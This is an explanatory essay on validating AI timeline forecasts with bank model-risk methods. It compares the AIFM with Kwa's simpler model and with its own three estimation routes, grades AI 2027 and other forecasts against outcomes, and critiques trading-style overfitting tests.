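A sensitivity test changes a model's parameters but keeps its equations, so anything the equations leave out is missing from every run. Banks test the equations by building a challenger, an alternative model of the same quantity, and comparing the two results. AI forecasters made two such comparisons in 2026, one between the AIFM and a simpler model and one between three methods inside the AIFM. The results roughly agreed both times, but this agreement is weaker evidence for the results the more the models had in common.

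### How a bank uses a challenger

A challenger can be a simpler model, a vendor's product, or a more accurate method that takes too long to run every day. Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, a bank may also use a model it has retired. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve suggests that for some models, comparing them with other models may be more practical than assessing the theory behind them.

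The home-loan model predicts defaults from unemployment and house prices. A challenger could instead follow the loans month by month, estimating how many borrowers fall one payment behind, how many of those fall two behind, and so on until default. The analyst gives both models the same loans and economic scenario. The main model might predict a default rate of 3% and the challenger 5%.

The analyst then removes the differences between the models one at a time. The main model counts a loan as defaulted after six missed payments and the challenger after three. Using three in both raises the main model's figure to 3.6%. The challenger's data also include a recession, and re-estimating the main model on those data raises its figure to 4.7%. The last 0.3 points come from the equations. In this invented case, 0.6 points of the gap were a difference in definitions, and 1.1 points were a disagreement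 about which past years are the best guide to next year, which the bank's managers can discuss without knowing any mathematics. (The split can change if the analyst makes the changes in a different order.)

The OCC (2011) advised banks to investigate gaps in this way, but warned that a gap does not prove the main model wrong, because the challenger's output is only another prediction. Actual outcomes are a better test. According to the OCC's handbook for examiners, a bank that adjusts a model should compare both the original and adjusted versions with what happened, and reconsider if the adjusted version does no better. JPMorgan's reviewers did not even compare the two models' outputs in 2012, when the new model's VaR was half the old model's.

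### The Basel Committee's test portfolios

Banks can't easily compare their models with competitors' models, because each bank holds different assets. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, solved this by giving large banks identical imaginary portfolios and collecting each bank's estimate of the risk.

Fifteen banks took part in the first exercise. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (January 2013) found that about a quarter of the variation between banks for a diversified portfolio came from multipliers, the factors by which supervisors scale up a model's output to set a capital requirement. Most of the variation from the models themselves came from a few modelling choices.

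The second exercise, in June 2013, used more realistic portfolios and 17 banks from nine countries. The results are in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). This table shows the capital that the banks' models implied for the two broadest portfolios:

| Implied capital requirement | Simpler positions only | Simple and complex positions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bank | €8.6 million | €6.3 million |
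| Median bank | €13.5 million | €15.3 million |
| Highest bank | €18.5 million | €19.7 million |
| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | 24% | 26% |
| The same share with every multiplier set to 3 | 26% | 30% |

Regulators had approved all of these models, yet the highest requirement was more than twice the lowest for the simpler portfolio and three times the lowest for the other. Differences in the multipliers did not explain the spread this time, since the relative spread grew slightly when the Committee made the multipliers equal.

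The banks' results differed partly because their models combined positions differently. Gains on some positions offset losses on others, so a whole portfolio is less risky than the sum of its parts. For the broadest portfolio, estimates of this reduction from the banks' VaR models ranged from 60% to 87%. If the separate risks add up to €100, a 60% reduction leaves €40 and an 87% reduction leaves €13.

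The Committee also tried to explain the spread through questionnaires about the banks' methods and supervisors' visits to six of the banks. Supervisors queried doubtful results in case a bank had entered the portfolio incorrectly. Analysts then recalculated each bank's VaR using the same length of past data, scaling method and percentile calculation, which removed about a third of the variation. The rest came from differences in the banks' calculations of the profits and losses the portfolio would have made on past days, which few people outside a bank would think of as a modelling choice.

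A parallel study of lending, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), compared how 32 banks rated the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but differed on how risky they were. A bank with a capital ratio of 10% on typical estimates might report 8% or 12% if its own estimates were outliers. The differences were greatest for loans to governments, which rarely default and so provide little data. AI timeline models could easily show the same pattern. They could all predict that more chips would bring the Automated Coder (AC) sooner but give arrival dates a decade apart.

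The Committee proposed fixing more of the modelling choices, without trying to decide which bank was right. But it also considered some diversity desirable, because the financial system could become less stable if all banks modelled risk the same way. Making every bank use the same data period would narrow the spread in their results even if the period were a bad one.

### When agreement is weak evidence

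The OCC treated a close match between a model and its benchmark as evidence in the model's favour, but warned that it could give "a false degree of comfort". Before 2008, S&P and Moody's both assumed a correlation of about 0.3, and their agreement gave investors that false comfort.

A little statistics shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose three methods estimate the date of AC, and each has an error with a standard deviation of 24 months. If the correlation between any two errors is *r*, the error of their average has a standard deviation of:

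24 × √[(1 + 2r) / 3] months

If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the result is 14 months, a large improvement. If *r* is 0.8, the result is 22 months, so the second and third methods improve it very little.

Close agreement between methods can be a sign of shared errors. If two methods have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 24 months, their dates will fall within three months of each other only about 7% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, this rises to 22%. So when methods that everyone considers very uncertain give nearly the same date, either they are more accurate than people thought or they share errors, and the agreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

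Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. Models that use the same data can still differ widely, as titotal's two accelerating curves did after being fitted to the same 11 points. The difference must then come from the models' structure or assumptions.

### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, is the closest thing the AIFM has to a bank's challenger model. It has 8 parameters, compared with the AIFM's 33, and the project took Kwa about 15 hours. He built it partly because he found the AIFM hard to understand and too sensitive to the behaviour of time horizons.

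The model follows the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, *f*. It has three equations:

rate of change of S = R × S^(1−β)

R = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ

f = 1 / [1 + (E / (C × S))^v]

S is software efficiency and C is computing power, so C × S is effective compute. R is research output and L is human labour. As in Davidson's model, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with more labour and more computing power.

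The term L / (1 − f) represents people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. When AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. At 99% automation, each gets 100 times as much, but if the exponent α is 0.2, this raises research output only 2.5-fold.

The last equation turns effective compute into automation. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly the share rises from there. Kwa chose these inputs from other timeline models and from asking around, and called them educated guesses:

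| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated, January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5–4.2 |
| Labour's share of returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Difficulty of finding new ideas, β | 0.3–1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then gradually slower |

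The median result is 99% automation of AI research in 2032. (The research note gives late 2032 in its introduction and mid-2032 further on.) A rough calculation gives a similar date, autumn 2031. With middle values of 37.5% for current automation and 2.85 for 1/v, effective compute must grow about 2 million-fold to reach 99%. At the current growth rate of 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years. In the full model, automation also speeds up research, which brings the date forward, while new ideas getting harder to find and slower chip growth delay it.

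Kwa assumed that time horizons do not grow superexponentially, that AI never automates quite all of AI research, and that faster work on automated tasks cannot make up for slow work on the others. He called these assumptions conservative, and all three push the date later. In banking, however, "conservative" usually means assuming a worse outcome. For someone deciding how soon safety measures must be ready, a later date is the less cautious assumption.

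One of Kwa's other simplifications pushes the date earlier. His formula for research output lets extra computing power make up for a shortage of labour without limit, so infinite computing power would give infinite progress, which it would not in the AIFM. Kwa argued that this hardly affects the results, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. Simplifications that move the date in different directions make it hard to tell whether a model is conservative overall, which illustrates why the OCC wanted banks making that claim to define and measure the conservatism.

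### What Kwa's result adds

Kwa concluded that the AIFM's findings are fairly robust to simplification. He removed the accelerating time horizon, full automation of coding and the separate treatment of research taste, and the model still predicted that AI would do nearly all AI research by the early 2030s. It also estimated that research output would be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. A critic therefore can't dismiss every early forecast just by rejecting those three features.

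Kwa kept other parts of the AIFM. Both models use effective compute to measure AI's ability, and an S-shaped curve to relate effective compute to automation. Kwa's path for computing power after 2030 approximates the AIFM's. If effective compute stops being a good guide to what AI can do, perhaps because developers run short of suitable training data, both models will be wrong in the same direction.

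The parts the models share are also the most influential. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the slowness of automation and the difficulty of finding new ideas (β) moved the date most, and the other parameters had modest effects. Raising β to 0.9 gave 2034, and dates after 2036 required both parameters to be high. One reader added stronger bottlenecks to the model and found that they delayed the date by perhaps two years, and that the shape of the automation curve seemed to matter a good deal. Nobody has yet measured that shape beyond its early part.

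Kwa went further and suspected that any reasonable timelines model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. He based this on trying variations of the AIFM, which support a claim about models built like the AIFM but provide little evidence about models that start from investment decisions or the supply of training data.

The two models also forecast different milestones. The AIFM's main outputs were dates for AC and for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), while Kwa's was a date for 99% automation of research tasks. With Lifland's settings, the AIFM gave late 2030 for AC. The gap of about two years between this date and Kwa's could come from Kwa's later-leaning assumptions, the different milestones, or both. No one has separated these effects the way an analyst would separate the two default rates in the home-loan example.

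### Three routes to an Automated Coder

Kwa had also suggested measuring AI's uplift to research directly, because he thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine how fast progress accelerates. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added such a method to the AIFM, along with one based on revenue. Its own reasons for looking beyond time horizons were that nobody knows what horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will accelerate.

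Each method estimates how much effective compute an AC requires, and the AIFM then calculates when the leading company will have that much:

- *Time horizon.* The forecaster extends METR's trend to the horizon that an AC would need.
- *Coding uplift.* The forecaster estimates how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies now, and how fast that speed-up is growing.
- *Revenue.* The forecaster relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its AI's ability, and guesses how much revenue it would have when AC arrives.

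For the revenue method, the modellers measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the leading AI was gaining about 15 points a year. The modellers expected revenue growth to slow soon and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year. A hypothetical company with revenue of $50 billion would reach a $1 trillion threshold in 22 months at fivefold annual growth and in 16 months at tenfold. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, none of which measures coding ability.

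Each forecaster gave uplift the most weight of the three methods. They reasoned that the level of uplift at AC is easier to judge than the horizon or the revenue, and that uplift's growth looks closer to a steady exponential.

### Working the uplift method

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the modellers extrapolate the amount above 1. This resembles the repair that a reader had proposed for the *AI 2027* forecast, in which only AI's contribution grows exponentially. In the simplest version, which leaves out the rest of the AIFM, the waiting time is:

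months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x now and 20x at AC, with a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028, the same date Lifland and colleagues report.

The current uplift is much less certain than this suggests. Kokotajlo's evidence included a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, and an April 2026 staff survey at the AI company Anthropic that averaged 4x. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the true uplift was 1.2x, the amount above 1 has to grow from 0.2 to 19. That takes 6.6 doublings, or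 about 33 months, and moves AC to May 2029.

The table shows how many months it takes to reach 20x from other starting points. The shortest doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys, after a correction described below, and the longest is twice Kokotajlo's median.

| Uplift now | Doubling in 3.5 months | Doubling in 5 months | Doubling in 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 | 89 |
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 | 66 |
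| 2x | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 27 |

The threshold matters far less. Uplift at AC is 32x in the full AIFM's median case, and using that instead of 20x adds less than four months. This supports the modellers' main reason for preferring uplift to time horizons. The forecast is still imprecise because the current uplift and its growth are uncertain.

The doubling time is based largely on two Anthropic surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew 12-fold, doubling every two months. The modellers lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the AI in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo chose an even longer median, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

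Employees may exaggerate their gains, but exaggerating by a constant factor would not affect the doubling time. If they always report three times the true gain, the current uplift would be 2x instead of 4x, but the true gain (the amount above 1) would still have grown 12-fold. The differences between the surveys are a bigger problem. The earlier figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean. A bank validator would ask for the same statistic from the same kind of employee before calculating a growth rate from two points.

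A large uplift may also not amount to an AC. One reader of the August forecast pointed out that AI could multiply human coders' output many times and still produce nothing without them. In Kwa's equations, AI that does 95% of the tasks makes people 20 times as productive, but the work stops if nobody does the other 5%. A company forced to choose between the AI and its engineers would therefore keep the engineers. The full AIFM avoids some of this difficulty by calculating when AI can do the whole range of coding tasks, but the calculation relies on extrapolating from the early part of the curve.

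### Whether the agreement justified more confidence

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave basically the same answer "independently", since he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates. He took the agreement as some reason for more confidence, so he made his final forecast for AC slightly narrower than the model's. The AI Futures Project called the agreement somewhat encouraging and stressed that its authors remained very uncertain.

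Some of that encouragement was justified. The methods use different measurements, and a flaw in METR's coding tasks would not affect a company's accounts. If the revenue method had given 2040, Kokotajlo would have had good reason to doubt the other two.

The three methods aren't fully independent, however, because they all use the same simulation and therefore share its projections of computing power, staff and algorithmic progress. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, noted that those projections dated from the previous December, and that he had since come to expect more spending on AI. If effective compute grows faster or slower than projected, all three dates move in the same direction. Kokotajlo also derived his 20x threshold from the AIFM's own figure of 32x, which he lowered because the AIFM doesn't account for people using AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than a person would.

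The people who chose the parameters already had forecasts for when AC would arrive. In April, when the AIFM still relied on time horizons, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported his median for AC as mid-2028. Four months later, the simple uplift calculation gave May 2028 with parameters he had chosen. He may well have avoided looking at the results, as the authors tried to do, but someone who expects AC in about two years will still tend to find a five-month doubling time more plausible than a ten-month one. The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased, and disclosed that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

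Comparing the forecasters is a harsher test than comparing the methods. All three people used the same model and the same three methods, then made their own adjustments:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile for AC | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

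The two forecasters' medians are 26 months apart, whereas changing the method barely moved Kokotajlo's date. The choice of parameters and the final adjustments therefore mattered more than the choice between time horizons, uplift and revenue. In November, less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up progress by an amount to which even Kokotajlo had assigned a probability of less than 4% in August.

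A validator could measure the dependence between the methods directly by rerunning all three with, say, half the projected growth in computing power and checking how closely their dates move together. Having Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo each set the parameters for a different method would show how much of the agreement came from one person choosing all the parameters.

### A better comparison

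The Basel exercises suggest how AI forecasters could compare their models properly. They would first agree on one milestone, such as the date when AI can do 99% of the tasks in AI research, weighted by the hours people spent on them in 2025. Builders of models that don't produce that date would have to add a conversion step and publish it separately, so that readers don't mistake a poor conversion for a disagreement about AI.

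Every model would then receive the same starting figures and the same paths for chip supply, prices and research staff. GATE would need two runs because it calculates investment in AI itself, one with its own investment path and one with the common path. The difference between their results would show how much the investment part of the model matters.

Comparing a model with its challengers takes more than one set of inputs. The Basel Committee used dozens of portfolios because models that agree on simple positions can disagree on complex ones. The AI equivalent would be to run the models on several scenarios, including one in which the supply of chips stops growing in 2028. In that scenario, a calendar trend and the AIFM would give different dates, even if they gave the same date in the ordinary case.

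The models should differ in structure. The AIFM and Kwa's model could both be included, but they should be treated as closely related. GATE would add a different account of spending and a different basis for estimating the computation that AGI requires. The retired *AI 2027* forecast could serve as another challenger with little extra work. At least one model should avoid using effective compute, for example by extrapolating the share of research tasks that companies report automating.

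Each model would have its own team, which would set the parameters and publish them, with reasons, before anyone ran the model. Teams could still correct mistakes afterwards, provided they published the original result alongside the corrected one. Publishing the parameters first would stop a team from quietly adjusting one after seeing an inconvenient date. It wouldn't remove bias, since every team would already know other forecasters' published dates.

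Finally, the organisers would write an account of each disagreement, changing one difference at a time as in the home-loan example. They might record that GATE's median was four years later than the AIFM's, with two years due to the computation required, one and a half to investment, and half a year unexplained. They would also need to examine similar medians, because two models can reach the same date through errors that cancel, or share a median while one gives a 5% chance of AC within a year and the other 25%.

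Such an exercise would take far longer than Kwa's 15 hours, and it might leave the range of dates as wide as before. The organisers should not make the models more alike just to narrow that range. If forecasters learn that most of a ten-year gap comes from one disputed assumption, they know what to measure next.

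## Testing past forecasts against outcomes

Models that agree can all be wrong, so banks also compare a model's forecasts with what happened. This is easiest for value at risk (VaR), because a bank makes a new forecast every trading day and soon learns the result. AI forecasters have far fewer results to check against, mostly for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, and the milestones that matter most have not yet been reached.

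### How banks backtest value at risk

An exception is a day on which a bank loses more than its VaR. At 99% confidence, a bank should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts the actual number into three zones. Zero to four exceptions is green, and the supervisor does nothing. Five to nine is yellow, and the supervisor usually raises the bank's capital requirement unless the bank can show that its model is sound. Ten or more is red, and the increase is automatic and the bank must start improving its model immediately. The current standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps these zones but calls the yellow one amber.

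The Committee added a middle zone because no single cut-off reliably separates good models from bad ones. The table, calculated from the Committee's 1996 figures, shows how often models of different quality would fall in each zone.

| Share of days the VaR really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
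| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that covers 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, but it still has a 44% chance of a green result. The Committee knew this and still preferred an imperfect rule to judgement alone.

The economist Paul Kupiec published a more formal test in 1995. It compares how probable the record is under two exception rates, the one the bank observed and the one its model implies. MathWorks, a maker of statistical software, gives a formula equivalent to:

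LR = 2 × ln{ [(x/N)^x × (1 − x/N)^(N−x)] / [p^x × (1 − p)^(N−x)] }

Here x is the number of exceptions, N the number of days and p the expected rate, which is 0.01 for a 99% VaR. With 10 exceptions in 250 days, the observed rate is 0.04, so:

LR = 2 × [10 × ln(0.04/0.01) + 240 × ln(0.96/0.99)] = 2 × (13.86 − 7.39) ≈ 13

If the model is accurate, LR approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. An LR of 13 is strong evidence against the model. The model passes with six exceptions (LR = 3.6) but fails with seven (LR = 5.5).

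Unlike the Basel zones, Kupiec's test also rejects models that are too cautious. JPMorgan's old 95% VaR model had no exceptions in a year when 12 or 13 were expected, which gives a likelihood ratio statistic of about 26. The bank was right to suspect that model, even though its replacement was worse.

Both methods treat each day as a separate trial, but exceptions often come in clusters, as they did in 2007 and 2008. The Basle Committee allowed for this in extreme cases. After a sudden change in markets, ten exceptions may all have the same cause, so the supervisor may simply tell the bank to update its model quickly.

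These tests need many forecasts of the same kind and a fixed rule for deciding whether each one was right. If a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time, a tester would need roughly 36 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level. The main output of an AI timeline model is a date for one event, such as the arrival of an Automated Coder (AC), so testers can compare it with only one outcome. By the time they know that outcome, the forecast will no longer be useful. Until then, they have to rely on intermediate predictions.

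### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it contains many dated, numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the predictions for 2025 with what had happened by February 2026 and expresses each result as a pace, where 100% means that reality is on schedule. For example, the scenario has a leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was valued at that amount in October, six months after publication, so by a simple calculation reality moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

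Their overall figure was about 65%, but individual results varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey, discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, erred in the same directions. They expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

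The result for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace predicted by a typical run of the original simulation that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 66% of the pace predicted by the faulty curve on the *AI 2027* website. A bank avoids this problem by recording each day's VaR before it knows the day's loss.

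The method of averaging matters almost as much. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Across all 15, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, while averaging by category gives 58–66%. As an invented example, suppose the seven computing predictions average 95% and the other eight average 57.5%. The mean of all 15 is then 75%. If computing is instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four average 57.5%, the mean falls to 65%.

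*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* defends averaging by category in a footnote. The authors were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI would be able to do with it, so they did not want computing power to dominate the grade. That is a good reason, but it would have been more persuasive in a scoring rule published with the scenario in April 2025 than in a footnote ten months later.

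These choices affect the date that readers take from the exercise. In the scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence occupies 2027, starting about 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 months by the pace gives a new starting date:

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Start of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average by category, February | April 2028 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February | December 2027 |
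| 75% | Mean of all predictions, February | August 2027 |
| 84% | Median of all predictions, February | May 2027 |

The same evidence can therefore move the estimated start of takeoff by almost a year. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the scenario has the right shape and only its speed is wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later on. When they allowed for this, a 65% pace put takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

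By August the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70–90%. Some of the increase came from new data, but the set of predictions had also changed. The project dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and its late-2025 computing predictions, which had mostly gone well. It also began to grade AI's uplift to research separately for public and internal systems. Removing old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but the two grades are therefore not directly comparable. Regrading the February list in August would have shown how much of the increase came from faster progress.

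The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts and published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and its result. Some of its grading decisions lowered its score. It had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR published a study that found AI was slowing programmers down. The project explained in reply to a reader that its estimate of uplift for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Uplift therefore seemed to have made no progress relative to the scenario, even though it had risen during the year, and the project thought this result was arguably too harsh.

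Predictions in words are easier to grade generously. The authors judged most of theirs to be on pace, including some about how companies train AI that they admitted were already true at publication. They also recorded misses. For example, the scenario gave the leading company an advantage of three to nine months over its competitors, but the authors estimated the real one at zero to two months. Readers would have more reason to trust an independent grader who applied a fixed rule, even if the conclusions were similar.

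### Forecasts that were too slow

*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress, but most other forecasts underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared his own and several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

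| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
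| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

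The errors in the table are large, but much of the underestimation has one cause, the faster trend after 2024, so they are not six independent failures. The Basle Committee gives a similar example, in which ten exceptions follow a sudden change in markets. Kupiec's test also cannot detect overconfidence from so few results. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted progress that was too slow. If those were 80% ranges, two misses out of five would give an LR of about 1, far below the 3.84 threshold.

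The timing of the comparison also matters, because Todd published it in October 2026, before many of the forecasts had reached their deadlines. A forecast that is too slow can be recognized as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but one that is too fast remains open until its deadline. Todd's prediction that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too fast. It would be fairer to wait until every question in a set had reached its deadline.

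Even so, some of the forecast errors are far too large for timing to explain, especially in mathematics. Most forecasters did better on the wider economy, correctly expecting little effect on GDP or employment by 2026. A forecaster can therefore be right about AI's economic effects so far and still badly underestimate its capabilities.

### The inputs to biological anchors

Nobody can yet check Ajeya Cotra's estimates of how much computation transformative AI requires, but enough time has passed to test the growth assumptions in her 2020 report. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Cotra's and Tom Davidson's models with Epoch AI's data and projections.

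Both models were close on spending and the price of computation. The superforecasters whose inputs moved Cotra's median to about 2090 expected much slower growth in spending, and so far their figures look much worse than hers. The models' large error was in algorithmic progress, with an assumed rate of about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth that the retrospective attributes to both models. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap. The rest comes from computing power, partly from longer training runs, which neither model included.

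Over six years, the difference between these growth rates compounds to a factor of almost 700. If transformative AI needed a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, developers would reach that level in about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, its date for artificial general intelligence moved about a decade earlier, to 2030. This shows how much the wrong inputs mattered, but not that the rest of the model is right, because 2030 is still only a forecast.

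Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered the rate to roughly 30% a year because she expected slower progress on transformative AI. Even 68% would have been too low, because later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was easy. Her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error in her forecast of algorithmic progress, and the original evidence accounts for the rest.

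Cotra had warned readers that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress", but the model's range of dates did not reflect that uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for using single values instead of distributions for algorithmic progress and the price of computation. As a result, it gave a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

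The 200% figure is an estimate. Thomas Kwa's research note for METR lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties in AI timelines. A bank testing its VaR has an advantage because it knows how much money it lost.

### Tests borrowed from trading

In *The Validation Crisis* (2026), Kacper Saks, an engineer who builds automated trading systems, argues that AI forecasters make a mistake that traders have learned to correct. He describes repeatedly finding strategies that would have made excellent profits on past prices but whose results collapsed under proper testing. Someone who tries 200 worthless strategies will probably find a few that look good by luck. Similarly, a forecaster who tries many curves, weights and thresholds may publish a combination that fits the past well only by luck.

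Saks recommends walk-forward testing, in which the tester rebuilds a forecast from the information available on its publication date and compares it with later events. Traders repeat this at successive dates, for example by fitting a strategy to prices from 2015 to 2019 and testing it on 2020, then fitting it to 2016 to 2020 and testing it on 2021. Saks identifies five AI forecasts old enough for at least a partial test, but does not score any of them against outcomes.

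METR's time horizon allows a simple version of this test. The longest 80% horizon was about 15 minutes in early 2025 and, according to Todd, reached three hours in April 2026, about 14 months later. The table extends several trends that forecasters were already considering in early 2025. The accelerating curve uses the central values from the *AI 2027* timelines forecast.

| Trend | Horizon after 14 months |
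|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 1.0 hour |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 2.2 hours |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 2.9 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.0 hours |
| Actual | About 3 hours |

The seven-month trend, which came from the longest run of data, did worst. The accelerating curve did best, but a steady doubling every 3.9 months would fit just as well, so the test provides little evidence of acceleration. METR also revised its set of tasks during this period, so small differences mean little.

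To measure overfitting, Saks adapts the deflated Sharpe ratio. A Sharpe ratio divides a strategy's average return, above that of a safe investment, by the standard deviation of its returns. The deflated version estimates the probability that the best strategy's record reflects more than luck, given how many strategies the trader tried. With normally distributed errors, Saks's version is:

D = Φ[(S − M) × √(T − 1) / √(1 + S²/2)]

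S is a score that stands in for the Sharpe ratio, M is the score expected by luck from the best of N worthless attempts, and T is the number of past periods. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Saks then multiplies the width of the forecast's interval by 2 − D, so the width barely changes if D is close to 1 and nearly doubles if D is close to 0.

Saks applied this to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated effective compute to predict AGI in 2027. Before calculating, Saks recorded a prediction that the interval would become at least 2.3 times as wide. With S at 2.5, T at 12 and N at about 36, M is 2.15 and D is 0.715, so the interval became only 1.285 times as wide. Saks reported the failed prediction prominently and blamed his overconfidence about the size of the correction.

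The prediction could not have succeeded, because D is a probability and 2 − D can therefore never exceed 2. Saks would have discovered this by testing the formula at its extremes, a standard step in validating a bank's model.

The result of 1.285 is not reliable either. Aschenbrenner gave no explicit interval, so Saks assigned one from 2025 to 2029. Saks also chose the value of S, and an S of 2 would make the interval 1.61 times as wide, while an S of 3 would make it only 1.12 times as wide. The calculation also appears to contain an error, because the book's general formula for M divides by the square root of T and the figure of 2.15 omits that step. With the division, M is 0.62, D is above 0.99 and the interval hardly changes.

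Saks acknowledges several obstacles to using a trading formula for AI. A trader can measure returns in money soon after making a trade, while AI capability has no agreed unit and many of the predicted events have not happened. The original formula also assumes that returns are independent, but one new training method can improve many capabilities at once. Saks tried to correct for this, but the correction failed to meet a standard Saks had set in advance. When the correlation between successive observations was 0.7, the method needed more than 60 observations, and the Aschenbrenner calculation had 12.

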